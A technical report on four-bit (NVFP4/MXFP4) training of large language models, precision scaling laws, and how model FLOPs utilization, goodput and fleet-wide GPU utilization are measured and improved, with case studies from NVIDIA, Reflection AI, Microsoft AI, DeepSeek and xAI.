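NVIDIA trained its 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The NVFP4 loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 loss for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did slightly better in mathematics. In coding it scored 56.7% against the FP8 model's 59.5%, a difference that NVIDIA suspects is noise.

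By the rule of thumb used for FP8 (ten times the compute for a 10% lower loss), a loss gap of 1.5% is equivalent to losing more than a quarter of the compute. NVIDIA closed the gap by switching to BF16 for the last 18% of the run. Switching only the forward pass reduced the gap to 0.5%, with just 6% of all the computation in BF16.

The run tested accuracy but could not show a speedup, because the program rounded numbers to NVFP4 and then multiplied them in BF16. NVIDIA disclosed this in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), which introduces a family of models. NVIDIA trained the larger ones with real FP4 arithmetic. All are mixture-of-experts models that replace most attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry a fixed amount of information from token to token.

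*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, that NVIDIA trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the six-operation rule, training Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 and nine times as many as the earlier run with a 12-billion-parameter model.

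To check how four-bit training was affecting Ultra, NVIDIA copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched the copies to BF16 and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. On average, the NVFP4 loss was less than 0.4% above that of the copies. This is a weaker test than a complete BF16 run, because the copies would retain any lasting harm from their earlier four-bit training. In complete comparisons on smaller models, the gap was also small, at under 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6% for one with 8 billion.

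Ultra's training diverged twice. The first divergence came after about 8 trillion tokens. Engineers had reduced the running totals of some gradients from 32 to 16 bits to speed up communication, and returning to 32 bits solved the problem. The second, at about 16 trillion tokens, remains unexplained. NVIDIA avoided it by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate sooner, and it shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens. A copy of the model run in BF16 also diverged, so four-bit arithmetic was not the immediate cause, although it may have contributed earlier in the run.

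By the end of Super's pretraining, the gradients of 7% of its parameters were exactly zero. In tests on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 because it rounded tiny gradients to zero. NVIDIA tried switching Super to MXFP8, an eight-bit format with small blocks, after 19 trillion tokens. The loss improved but the test scores did not, so NVIDIA trained the released model in NVFP4 to the end.

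### Measured speed on Blackwell

In theory, FP4 arithmetic is four times as fast as BF16 on a GB200 and six times as fast on the newer GB300, but measured gains for complete training programs are much smaller.

The project *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) trained a small model on about 4.5 trillion tokens with NVIDIA's recipe and gained roughly 20% over BF16. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measured 18,812 tokens per second on a GB200 in BF16 and 27,622 with NVIDIA's standard NVFP4 software. Custom code that merges conversion with neighbouring steps reached 33,244 in NVFP4 and 37,877 in MXFP4. *miniTE* (2026) found that in reinforcement learning, the standard NVFP4 software was about 5% slower than BF16, while an optimized version was 39% faster.

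| Measurement | Speed relative to BF16 |
|---|---|
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, custom MXFP4, GB200 | 2.01 |
| *Quartet II*, 1.1 billion parameters, RTX 5090 | 1.85 |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, custom NVFP4, GB200 | 1.77 |
| *Quartet II*, 3.3 to 11 billion parameters, B200 | 1.48 to 1.68 |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, standard NVFP4, GB200 | 1.47 |
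| *miniTE*, optimized, reinforcement learning | 1.39 |
| *Dory1.0-4B*, standard NVFP4 | About 1.2 |
| *miniTE*, standard NVFP4, reinforcement learning | About 0.95 |

As with FP8, the parts of a training step that stay in longer formats limit the gain. In the RTX 5090 test, these parts took about 60% of the time once the multiplications ran in FP4. Even the fastest GB200 version reached only about 22% of the chip's peak FP4 rate.

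Some of the gain on the GB200 also comes from memory, because the BF16 program recomputed one block in eight, while the FP4 programs recomputed only one in 32. MXFP4's 14% lead over NVFP4 in that test would not make up for the 36% more tokens it needed in NVIDIA's comparison.

All these figures use BF16 as the baseline. A company that already trains in FP8 on Blackwell has less to gain from FP4, because Blackwell chips run FP8 at twice the BF16 rate and do the rescaling in hardware.

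Owners of Blackwell chips can try FP4 with a software update. H100s can't multiply four-bit numbers directly, so they would have to convert them to a longer format first, and the arithmetic would be no faster than before.

### Four-bit storage on Hopper

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless used four-bit numbers on Hopper GPUs. Their program stores and sends activations in MXFP4 but multiplies in FP8. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token's activations often have to go to experts on other GPUs. The program converts them to MXFP4 just before sending them, which reduces traffic from about 1.03 to 0.53 bytes per number, including scaling factors. It also keeps the four-bit copies for the backward pass.

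Before multiplying, the program has to turn the numbers back into FP8. Going through BF16 would take extra time and memory, so the program rearranges the bits directly. Four MXFP4 blocks of 32 numbers make up one FP8 block of 128. The program bases the new block's factor on the largest of the four old factors and lowers the exponents in the other blocks to compensate. This is simple because MXFP4 factors are powers of two. Gradients stay in FP8 because converting them took more time than sending smaller messages saved.

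Zhang and colleagues tested this on the same 671-billion-parameter model and 256 GPUs they had used for training in BF16 and FP8. The columns show tokens per GPU per second and the share of each GPU's 80 GB of memory in use.

| What the program recomputes | FP8 | FP8 with MXFP4 storage |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, normalization and experts | 1,157 (74.2%) | 1,156 (59.4%) |
| Attention, normalization and ordinary feed-forward layers | Out of memory | 1,248 (60.6%) |
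| One projection within attention | Out of memory | 1,302 (70.1%) |

The first row shows that four-bit storage doesn't speed up training by itself. It frees 14.8% of the GPU's memory, or 11.8 GB. The program can then keep activations that it would otherwise discard and recalculate, which makes training 12.5% faster. But it can't get the full memory saving and the full speed-up at the same time. At 1,302 tokens per second, it uses only 4 percentage points less memory than the FP8 version.

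The method slows training when memory is not the bottleneck. On a model with 236 billion parameters, FP8 alone fitted into memory at all three levels of recomputation and was 1 to 8% faster than FP8 with MXFP4 storage. For the same reason, the method should help less on H200s, which have 141 GB of memory, than on H100s.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on quality only with a 16-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens, about 1% of the tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3. The final loss was 0.61% higher than with BF16, compared with 0.29% higher for FP8. By the same rule of thumb, the extra loss relative to FP8 is equivalent to about 7% of the compute, which would cancel more than half of the 12.5% gain. The method is 16% faster than BF16, but its higher loss would cancel nearly all of that gain.

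### Do fewer bits always pay?

Faster arithmetic lets a company train a larger model or use more tokens for the same money, but each parameter then stores less information. Researchers weigh one against the other with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small training runs. The usual starting point is:

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

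*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), by Tanishq Kumar and colleagues, replaced N with a smaller number of effective parameters. If all the numbers in training have P bits, the formula is:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

The study assumed that compute is proportional to the number of bits and estimated that the best width is 7 to 8 bits for any compute budget. It also predicted that going below four bits would require models more than four times as large.

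The reason why the budget drops out also gives a simple test for four bits. Suppose that four-bit training is s times as fast as eight-bit training. The same budget then buys s times as much of the product of parameters and tokens. If a four-bit run makes each parameter worth a fraction p of an eight-bit one, and each token worth a fraction t, four bits pay when:

s × p × t > 1

An optimum of 7 to 8 bits corresponds to a γ of about 4. At that value, a four-bit parameter is worth about 0.39 of an eight-bit one. Doubling the speed doesn't make up for this, because 2 × 0.39 is 0.78, which is less than 1.

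Better rounding methods have since changed the result. *QuEST* (2025) shortened the weights and activations of models with up to 800 million parameters and found the best trade-off at about four bits. Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, trained models entirely in MXFP4 and fitted separate losses for the forward and backward passes:

loss = (A ÷ (N × p)^α + B ÷ (D × t)^β)^γ + E

Here γ is a different constant from the one above. Castro and colleagues treated FP8 as lossless and found that p was 0.64 and t was 0.94 for their method. If FP4 runs twice as fast as FP8, the product of p, t and the speedup is 1.2, so FP4 is better than FP8. They concluded that training models such as Llama 3 in FP4 might have been the best choice.

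With their values, this conclusion holds only if four-bit training is at least 1.66 times as fast as FP8. They measured a speed-up of up to 1.8 times, but only for a single transformer block on an RTX 5090. In the B200 tests of *Quartet II*, whole models trained 1.48 to 1.68 times as fast as in BF16, which is slower than FP8.

However, large models probably need a smaller speed-up for four-bit training to be worthwhile. Castro and colleagues fitted p and t on models with only 30 million parameters. The gap of less than 0.4% in Nemotron 3 Ultra equals about 8% of the compute, so even a speed-up of 1.1 over BF16 would be worthwhile.

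*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the most compute-efficient width is between four and eight bits and rises with the compute budget. It also found that at low precision, adding training data eventually makes a model worse. Kim and colleagues agree that larger compute budgets call for more bits. They argue that low-precision numbers cause an error that neither more parameters nor more data can remove, and they add it to the scaling-law formula as a constant for each pass.

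Their example is a weight whose ideal value is 0.25 but which can only round to 0 or 1. While the rounded weight is 0, training pushes the exact copy up until it rounds to 1, then pushes it back down. The rounded weight repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 for as long as training lasts, although staying at 0 would give a lower loss. This error hardly matters in a small training run, where other errors are larger, but it remains in a large run as the others shrink.

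| Study | Best width | Does it depend on the budget? |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Precision* | 7 to 8 bits | No |
| *QuEST* | About 4 bits | Not examined |
| *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* | 4 to 8 bits | Yes, it rises |
| Castro and colleagues | 4 bits for many current models | It depends on model size and tokens per parameter |
| Kim and colleagues | 4 bits for small runs, 8 for large ones | Yes, it rises |

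Kim and colleagues assume that MXFP8 is 1.8 times as fast as BF16 and that NVFP4 is three times as fast. They calculate that the forward pass should switch from four bits to eight at a budget of about 10²⁰ operations, and the backward pass at about 5 × 10²². Four bits remain the better choice up to a larger budget in the backward pass because it accounts for two-thirds of the work and its rounding errors do less harm. With current software, however, a four-bit backward pass isn't always faster. In the tests of *miniTE*, the fastest versions used NVFP4 in the forward pass and BF16 in the backward pass.

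Ultra's budget was more than 100 times the level at which this law recommends eight bits everywhere. But the largest model behind the law had 0.9 billion parameters, and its longest run took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, so the higher threshold is a 250-fold extrapolation. NVIDIA's results also fit poorly with a constant error, because the relative gap shrank as the models grew. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a theoretical study, found that with a simple training method and stochastic rounding, low precision need not set a minimum error if model size and training time both grow.

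For now, the large runs are better evidence than the extrapolation, and they support four-bit training on Blackwell for companies whose software achieves a real speed-up. The evidence still lacks a complete BF16 run at Ultra's scale, which would take another 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

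## Utilization within a training run

Shorter number formats raise a chip's peak rate, but training leaves most of that peak unused. Two large runs, described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), used about a fifth of their chips' BF16 peak. They also lost 10 to 23% of their time to crashes, slowdowns and other interruptions. Better software and more careful operation can recover part of this lost capacity, on old chips as well as new ones.

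### What each measure counts

A company can work out its MFU from the speed of training:

MFU = tokens per second × operations needed per token ÷ (number of chips × peak rate)

The "GPU utilization" shown in monitoring tools is the share of time in which a chip is running at least one kernel. A chip can therefore score 100% while its arithmetic units are mostly idle because data hasn't arrived. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that in memory-bound work, GPU utilization may stay high while model FLOPs utilization (MFU) drops.

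Hardware utilization counts the recalculation of discarded activations, which MFU excludes. Google trained its model PaLM on 6,144 TPUs with a hardware utilization of 57.8% and an MFU of 46.2%, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026).

Goodput measures the share of a run's time spent on new training steps, rather than the speed of those steps. It falls when a run crashes, because the run has to restart and repeat the steps since its last checkpoint, the saved copy from which it resumes.

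Suppose a chip is always busy and performs arithmetic at 60% of its peak rate, but spends a third of its time recomputing results it had lost. Its utilization measures then depend on why it lost them.

| Measure | The program discarded activations to save memory | A crash wiped out recent steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | 100% | 100% |
| Hardware utilization | 60% | 60% |
| MFU | 40% | 60% |
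| Goodput | 100% | 67% |
| MFU × goodput | 40% | 40% |

The chip does useful work at 40% of its peak in both cases, and only the product of MFU and goodput gives that figure both times. (A third is on the high side for activations. Recalculating all of them adds one forward pass, or two operations per parameter, to the usual six, which makes a quarter of the total.)

### MFU depends on the peak

DeepSeek put the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 at 2.664 million hours on H800s, which have the same peak rate as H100s but slower links to other chips. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the six-operation rule gives:

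6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ÷ (2.664 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 343 TFLOP/s per chip

This is 35% of the chip's BF16 peak and 17% of its FP8 peak. The rule leaves out part of the work in attention, so the true figures are slightly higher. If the chip-hours include time lost to crashes, MFU while the run was active was higher still.

Neither peak is quite right for a run that mixes formats. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a study by NVIDIA engineers, weight the peaks by the work done in each format:

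effective peak = all operations ÷ sum over formats of (operations in the format ÷ peak of the format)

If 90% of DeepSeek-V3's operations ran in FP8 and the rest in BF16, the effective peak would be about 1,800 TFLOP/s and the MFU would be 19%.

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives an MFU of about 54% for training Llama 3 405B on H100s in BF16. In FP8, the MFU was only about 43%, but training was 1.6 times as fast.

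The reverse happened in a run on 6,144 GB200s that Pedersen and colleagues monitored for 711 hours. While looking for faults, the engineers switched several times from a mixture of NVFP4, FP8 and BF16 to BF16 alone. MFU rose only because BF16's peak throughput is lower. The speed stayed roughly the same, so the shorter formats had made this run almost no faster, whatever speedup they give in benchmarks.

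Using the BF16 peak for every run avoids this problem, since MFU then rises only if the chip does more useful work per second. However, MFU measured this way can exceed 100%, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* points out. By the paper's formula, its fastest four-bit run comes to 88% of a GB200's BF16 peak. All MFU figures below use the BF16 peak unless they say otherwise.

### Checking MFU against the hardware

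MFU is also only as good as the count of operations behind it. Pedersen and colleagues checked it with two readings that NVIDIA chips provide for any program, the share of cycles in which the tensor cores are active and the clock speed:

hardware utilization ≈ share of cycles with active tensor cores × clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed

They compared this with the reported MFU of 608 training jobs that an NVIDIA research group ran over two weeks in 2025, each on 8 to 5,888 H100s. Both measures averaged 25%. The two measures agreed less well for individual jobs, with a correlation of 0.53, which rose to 0.78 after excluding 82 jobs whose software had miscounted the operations.

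One job on 288 GPUs reported a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 54%, which made it look like one of the best in the fleet, although the hardware readings came to 26%. The model compressed its activations before sending them to the experts, but the software counted the experts' work as if the activations were still full width. Correcting the count lowered the MFU to 18%.

The same readings revealed a problem in a separate run training a robot-control model on 256 H100s. Someone had left a debugging option on, which made the GPUs exchange extra checks through the CPUs every time they communicated. Switching it off raised utilization by a factor of 2.5. Gains like this are large but one-off, and they exist only where nobody has been monitoring utilization. Before the study, only about 20% of the workloads in the fleet reported MFU.

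In a third case, the software reported an MFU of 26% for a video model, while the hardware readings gave 34%. Pedersen and colleagues call this a miscount too, because the software left out recomputed activations, and they give a corrected MFU of 33%. But the usual definition of MFU excludes recomputation, so 26% was the correct MFU and 33% is the hardware utilization.

### Memory traffic and recomputation

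Large matrix multiplications keep a chip's arithmetic units busy, but memory bandwidth limits the speed of steps such as normalization. These perform only a few operations per byte fetched, far below the H100's threshold of 295. Running three such steps as separate kernels takes six memory transfers, because each kernel reads its data from memory and writes the result back. A fused kernel performs all three steps with one read and one write, so it can run about three times as fast.

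Speeding up one step of training has a smaller effect on the whole run, because that step takes up only part of the time. Microsoft AI replaced a kernel that prepared tokens for the experts in a mixture-of-experts model and used only 10% of the available memory bandwidth. The new kernel used about 80%, and overall training became 3% faster.

Many such repairs add up. Patel and Nishball tracked the training of a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s across successive versions of NVIDIA's software. Between January and December 2024, MFU on the same chips rose from 34% to 54% in BF16 because of better fused kernels and leaner communication routines. In FP8 it rose from 29.5% to 39.5% of the FP8 peak. The tests used NVIDIA's scripts on NVIDIA's own cluster, so these are a vendor's figures. They also show that the easy gains run out, since performance for a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, improved only slightly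 between November 2024 and April 2025.

Recomputation saves memory by repeating arithmetic. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that, on B300s, recalculating every layer cut activation memory by nearly two-thirds and reduced speed by about a fifth.

The alternative is to store activations in the host computer's memory and fetch them back for the backward pass. Microsoft AI did this on GB200s, which freed enough memory for a layout with less communication and helped raise MFU from 18% to 20%. Tao and colleagues rejected it because the connection to the host in their servers could carry only about a sixth of the activations in time. They estimated that an H100 could store roughly a third this way, because Hopper servers have the same connection but their chips produce activations more slowly.

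### Communication

Chips that train a model together have to exchange activations and gradients. If this takes a share c of each step and the arithmetic units stand idle meanwhile, hiding all of it behind computation would give:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − c)

Tao and colleagues found that traffic between experts took 14.8% of the time in a test on four B300s, so perfect overlap would have made training 17% faster. They split each batch in two so that one half could communicate while the other computed, but this gained only 1%. Communication also needs the chip's processors and memory, and when it ran alongside computation, the expert traffic took twice as long and the matrix multiplications took 20% longer.

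Other changes helped more. Microsoft AI let the network cards read and write the GPUs' memory directly, which improved the overlap between communication and computation and made training about 1.1 times as fast. Reflection AI found that its normalization kernel occupied so many of the chip's processors that communication had to wait. Switching to a different kernel cut the time per step by 10%.

Utilization also depends on which machines a job runs on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that placing a job on random machines in a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower because of congestion. Utilization also varies between clouds. According to Patel and Nishball, one of Google's older H100 offerings reached an MFU 10% below the average for a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 to 20% below it for a mixture-of-experts model. The mixture-of-experts model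 communicates more, so its larger gap suggests that the network was the cause. An owner can add a better network to old chips.

### Idle pipeline stages

A model that is too large for one chip can be split into consecutive groups of layers, called pipeline stages, with each stage on different chips. The program divides the batch into microbatches and sends them through the stages one after another. The last stage is idle until the first microbatch reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work while later stages are still processing the last microbatch.

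With p stages and m microbatches, each stage works for m time slots, but the whole batch needs m + p − 1 slots, because the last microbatch enters after m − 1 slots and then takes p more. If all stages take equally long:

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

For 16 stages and 64 microbatches, this is 15 ÷ 79, or 19%. With 256 microbatches it would be 5.5%.

The formula also explains why MFU tends to fall as a company puts more chips on the same model. If the company doubles its chips by running two copies of the pipeline and splits the same batch between them, each copy gets 32 microbatches and the idle share rises from 19% to 32%. Larger batches would prevent this, but beyond a certain size they improve the model less per token, so the company would get less capability per operation despite the higher MFU.

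Another remedy is to give each chip several thin slices of the model instead of one thick one. With four slices per chip, the idle share in the example drops to 5.5% with the same batch, but activations cross between chips four times as often.

### Slow machines

All the chips have to finish a step before the next step can begin, so the slowest chip determines how long each step takes. Reflection AI pretrained its model Beam on 6,144 GB300s in 1,536 machines. If each machine had a one-in-a-thousand chance of stalling during a given step, about four steps in five would be delayed.

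Reflection AI grades its machines and uses only the best 16 of the 18 in each rack for training. The other two run less urgent jobs and replace machines that fail. These spares make up 11% of the installed chips, and the training run's MFU and goodput both exclude them.

Some delays come from software. Python programs occasionally pause to clear unused data from memory, and if thousands of them pause at different times, each pause makes all the other programs wait. Reflection AI made them all pause at the same time, once every 50 steps.

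### Crashes and restarts

Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days, including 1.7 days in which the cluster served other purposes. In the remaining 20.2 days, the run recovered from an interruption 103 times, or once every 4.7 hours on average. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step. The chips then needed another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their normal speed, and 50 minutes to reach 95%. Reflection AI estimates that a typical restart loses roughly an hour in total. Nineteen times, the run crashed again before it was back at full speed.

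Goodput over the whole period was 77.0%, so the run lost about five days. Other uses of the cluster took up 1.7 of those days, and 103 restarts of median length would account for another 0.7. The other 2.6 days must have gone mostly to repeating lost steps and to restarts that took far longer than the median.

With a fifth of the training steps left, the engineers relaunched the run with better-tuned alarms, a different checkpoint schedule and stricter detection of faulty hardware. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, so the same chips made 26% more progress per day. That gain is larger than most companies can expect from switching to FP8, although the 92.3% figure covers only 3.4 days.

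How often to save a checkpoint is a matter of arithmetic. If saving holds up training for s seconds, a run saves every T seconds, and crashes come every F seconds on average, each crash costs half an interval of repeated work:

share of time lost = s ÷ T + T ÷ (2 × F)

A training run loses the least time when the interval between checkpoints is T = √(2 × s × F), where s is the pause for each checkpoint and F is the average time between crashes. With a crash every 4.7 hours and a ten-second pause, the best interval is just under ten minutes, and 3.4% of training time is lost. With a one-second pause, the best interval is about three minutes, and the loss falls to 1.1%. Microsoft AI shortened the pause by first copying the model to the host's memory, then letting a separate process write it to storage while training continued.

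Microsoft AI trained its base model MAI-Base-1, which has 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active, on 8,192 GB200s with a goodput of 90.0%. The other 10% amounted to 51 lost hours, which implies that the run took about 510 hours. Of the lost time, 18 hours came from slower running, 14 from periods without any training steps, and 6.5 from repeated steps. Microsoft AI does not break down the remaining 12.5 hours.

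The two goodput figures are not directly comparable because Microsoft AI counts slow running against goodput, while Reflection AI counts it against MFU. This is why Beam's MFU was 21% in steady running but 18% on average. By Reflection AI's definition, MAI-Base-1 would have had a goodput of 94 to 96%. Multiplying MFU by goodput gives a safer comparison. Over the whole run, MAI-Base-1 achieved about 18% of its chips' peak (20% × 90.0%) and Beam about 14% (18% × 77.0%). The underlying figures are the companies' own, and Microsoft also rents out such clusters.

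### How high MFU can go

Even perfect software would not reach 100% of the advertised peak. When Pedersen and colleagues ran a large BF16 matrix multiplication continuously on an H100, the chip lowered its clock to stay within its power and temperature limits. It averaged 1,352 MHz, but the advertised peak assumes 1,830 MHz. At the lower speed, the chip would reach only 74% of the peak even if its tensor cores were active in every cycle. The exact limit varies with the load and the cooling, but the 54% in NVIDIA's benchmarks is close to three-quarters of this 74%.

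The highest figure for 2026 is an MFU of 44%, calculated from the speed of the BF16 test in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* using the paper's formula. The test used a dense model with 8 billion parameters on GB200s. The formula counts attention between all pairs of tokens, but a language model needs only half of them, since each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Counting only that half lowers the MFU to 39%. Tao and colleagues reached 34 to 40% with mixture-of-experts models on 16 to 512 B300s.

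| Measurement | Chips | MFU (BF16 peak) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Nishball, Llama 3 405B, dense | 576 to 2,304 H100s | 54% | NVIDIA benchmark |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, 8 billion parameters, dense | GB200s | 39 to 44% | Benchmark |
| Llama 3 405B, dense, as cited in *MLSYSIM* | 16,384 H100s | 38 to 43% | Full run, 2024 |
| Tao and colleagues, 13 billion to 1.2 trillion parameters, sparse | 16 to 512 B300s | 34 to 40% | Benchmark |
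| DeepSeek-V3, sparse, FP8 | H800s | 35% | Full run, 2024 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 608 jobs | 8 to 5,888 H100s | 25% | Everyday work |
| Reflection AI, Beam, sparse | 6,144 GB300s | 21% | Full run |
| Microsoft AI, MAI-Base-1, sparse | 8,192 GB200s | 20% | Full run |

Full training runs usually reach lower utilization than benchmarks. Tao and colleagues sent tokens to experts at random, which spreads the work evenly, while a real router overloads some experts and leaves others idle. Their largest test also used only 512 chips, while full runs use thousands. Microsoft AI gave up some speed so that two identical runs would produce the same model, bit for bit. Llama 3 reached 54% utilization in NVIDIA's benchmark, but about 41% when Meta trained it on seven times as many chips, and 38% once the documents became very long.

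Newer chips are also harder to use fully. A GB300's BF16 peak is 2.3 times an H100's, but each chip in Beam's cluster had the same 400 gigabits per second of network between racks as the H100s in NVIDIA's test cluster had between servers. In steady running, Beam's GB300s each delivered about 470 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, only 1.4 times the 343 that DeepSeek's H800s delivered using FP8 and software two generations older. A well-run Hopper fleet can therefore come closer to the newer chips' performance than the peak rates suggest.

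On this evidence, a reasonable ceiling on utilization for large runs on Hopper chips is about 50% for dense models and 35 to 40% for mixture-of-experts models. The dense figure allows a little for the difference between NVIDIA's benchmark and real work. The mixture-of-experts figure is less certain because it is based on one full run and on benchmarks with other chips.

Companies with low model FLOP utilization (MFU) have the most to gain. Raising MFU from 25% to 40% makes training 1.6 times as fast, which is equivalent to about six months of growth in the world's fleet if the fleet grows 2.5-fold a year. A company that already reaches 40% with a mixture-of-experts model has almost nothing left to gain. Raising MFU also takes less expert labour than it used to. In *InfraRSI* (2026), an automated system tuned the training of four models on 8 to 16 Hopper GPUs each and raised their average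 MFU from 17.4% to 30.0%.

A change that lowers MFU can still be worthwhile if it reduces the computation a model needs. While developing MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI moved from 192 experts to 512 and made other changes that let the model reach the same quality with 1.69 times less computation. MFU fell from 22% to 20%, but the company accepted this because the net result was still about 1.5 times as much effective compute.

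## Utilization across a whole fleet

A company whose large training runs reach an MFU of 35% can average less than half that across its fleet. Its other chips run small experiments, answer users or stand idle, and together they may outnumber the chips in large runs. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving users and the other half to research and development. In 2024, most of the research and development share went to experiments rather than final training runs.

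The average for a fleet is:

fleet MFU = sum over uses of (share of chip-hours × MFU of that use)

Here is an invented but plausible example.

| Use | Share of chip-hours | MFU | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 25% | 35% | 8.75 points |
| Small experiments | 25% | 15% | 3.75 points |
| Serving and other text generation | 30% | 5% | 1.5 points |
| Idle | 20% | 0% | 0 points |

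The fleet's MFU is 14%. Raising the MFU of the large runs from 35% to 40% would add 1.25 points, while filling the idle hours with more small experiments would add 3.

Average utilization is low even for training alone. In a two-week review of NVIDIA's internal clusters, Pedersen and colleagues found an average training MFU of about 20%, below the 35 to 50% they consider healthy. NVIDIA (2026) later took hardware readings over 54.8 million GPU-hours and found an average of 17.2% for language-model training, while the best-tuned runs reached 30 to 40%. Raising that average to 30% would let the same chips train 1.7 times as fast, equivalent to about seven months of growth if the world's fleet grows 2.5-fold a year.

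### What xAI's 11% measures

The Information, a technology news site, reported in spring 2026 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had an MFU of about 11% on roughly 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. Its source had seen the data in an internal xAI memo. A researcher at a rival company called the figure appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors had difficulty getting past 40%.

The 11% and 40% figures probably don't measure the same thing. The Information's article applies the 11% to all of xAI's chips and attributes low utilization partly to pauses while researchers study one result before starting the next run, so it sounds like a fleet average. The 40% is close to what companies publish for single large runs. NVIDIA's 17 to 20% is a better comparison, and xAI's figure was more than half as high.

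Slow training software may explain part of the gap. gentic.news' *xai drops jax builds custom c*, an AI-assisted news report, repeats SemiAnalysis's claim that xAI's training programs, written with Google's JAX framework, ran at an MFU below 10%. The site warns that the figure is unverified. If it is right, chips that ran these programs all day would still have averaged an MFU below 10%, so the memo's figure doesn't necessarily mean that many chips were idle.

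xAI is replacing JAX with its own program in C. According to Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026), Musk said it could be more than ten times as fast on very large runs. Starting from an MFU of 10%, a tenfold speed-up in the same number format would take the chip's entire peak, and no large run has come near that.

Press coverage has also confused MFU with the share of chips in use. Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* equates the 11% with about 60,000 working GPUs. It compares this with 43% for Meta and 46% for Google, but those figures match the MFU of single training runs, Llama 3 and PaLM, so they don't measure utilization across either company's fleet. The article also reports that xAI is aiming for 50%. That would be excellent for one large run, and I know of no fleet average close to it.

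A fleet's MFU can also rise without any benefit. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a short summary of the same news report, adds that some xAI teams reran finished tests to improve their usage figures.

 Repeated work of that kind counts towards MFU like any other arithmetic, so a company also has to ask what its jobs are for.

### Hours lost between runs

Clusters often have long queues and idle chips at the same time. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) tracked one research cluster for ten days. The median wait was nearly two hours for jobs that needed one GPU and two days for jobs that needed several, yet the cluster used only 29% of its GPU computing capacity and 16% of its GPU memory.

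Fixed quotas are one cause of low utilization. *DeepShare* (2026) examined a university cluster whose managers had divided 219 older GPUs among 12 groups with fixed monthly quotas. Researchers submitted most jobs between 10 a.m. and noon and between 2 and 6 p.m. A busy group would use up its quota and have to queue while other groups' GPUs stood idle. Average GPU utilization over a week was 19.8%. The paper cites studies of production clusters that found 25 to 52%.

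Chips can also sit idle because they are scattered. If eight machines each have one free GPU, a job that needs eight GPUs in the same machine still has to wait. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of Alibaba's clusters in which many GPUs were idle, but they were spread across machines, lacked free CPUs, sat too far apart in the network or were reserved. Better scheduling software can move small jobs together to free whole machines. It can also lend out reserved chips if the borrower's job can stop at short notice.

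A cluster with a single purpose wastes much less. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes 800 H100s that one project used to train Japanese medical language models. Cancelled jobs took up 73.5% of the GPU time, but much of that time produced usable models, because the developers routinely set the maximum length of a run too high and stopped it once the model no longer improved. Failed jobs made up 16.9% of all jobs but only 0.3% of GPU time, because most crashed early.

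Jobs on a single machine kept their GPUs busy for a median of 23.4% of the time, compared with 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 machines. However, jobs on four machines or fewer took up only 4.6% of the GPU time, so using those hours perfectly would have gained the project less than 5%. The large gains are in clusters that many groups share.

### Why serving uses so little of the peak

An H100 running a 70-billion-parameter model in FP8 for a single user can generate at most about 48 tokens per second, because it has to read all 70 GB of parameters from memory for each token. Each token takes 140 billion operations, so at that rate the chip performs 6.7 TFLOP/s, or 0.3% of its FP8 peak. Konishi and colleagues observed a memory bandwidth of 3,316 GB per second on their H100s, so real chips can get close to this limit.

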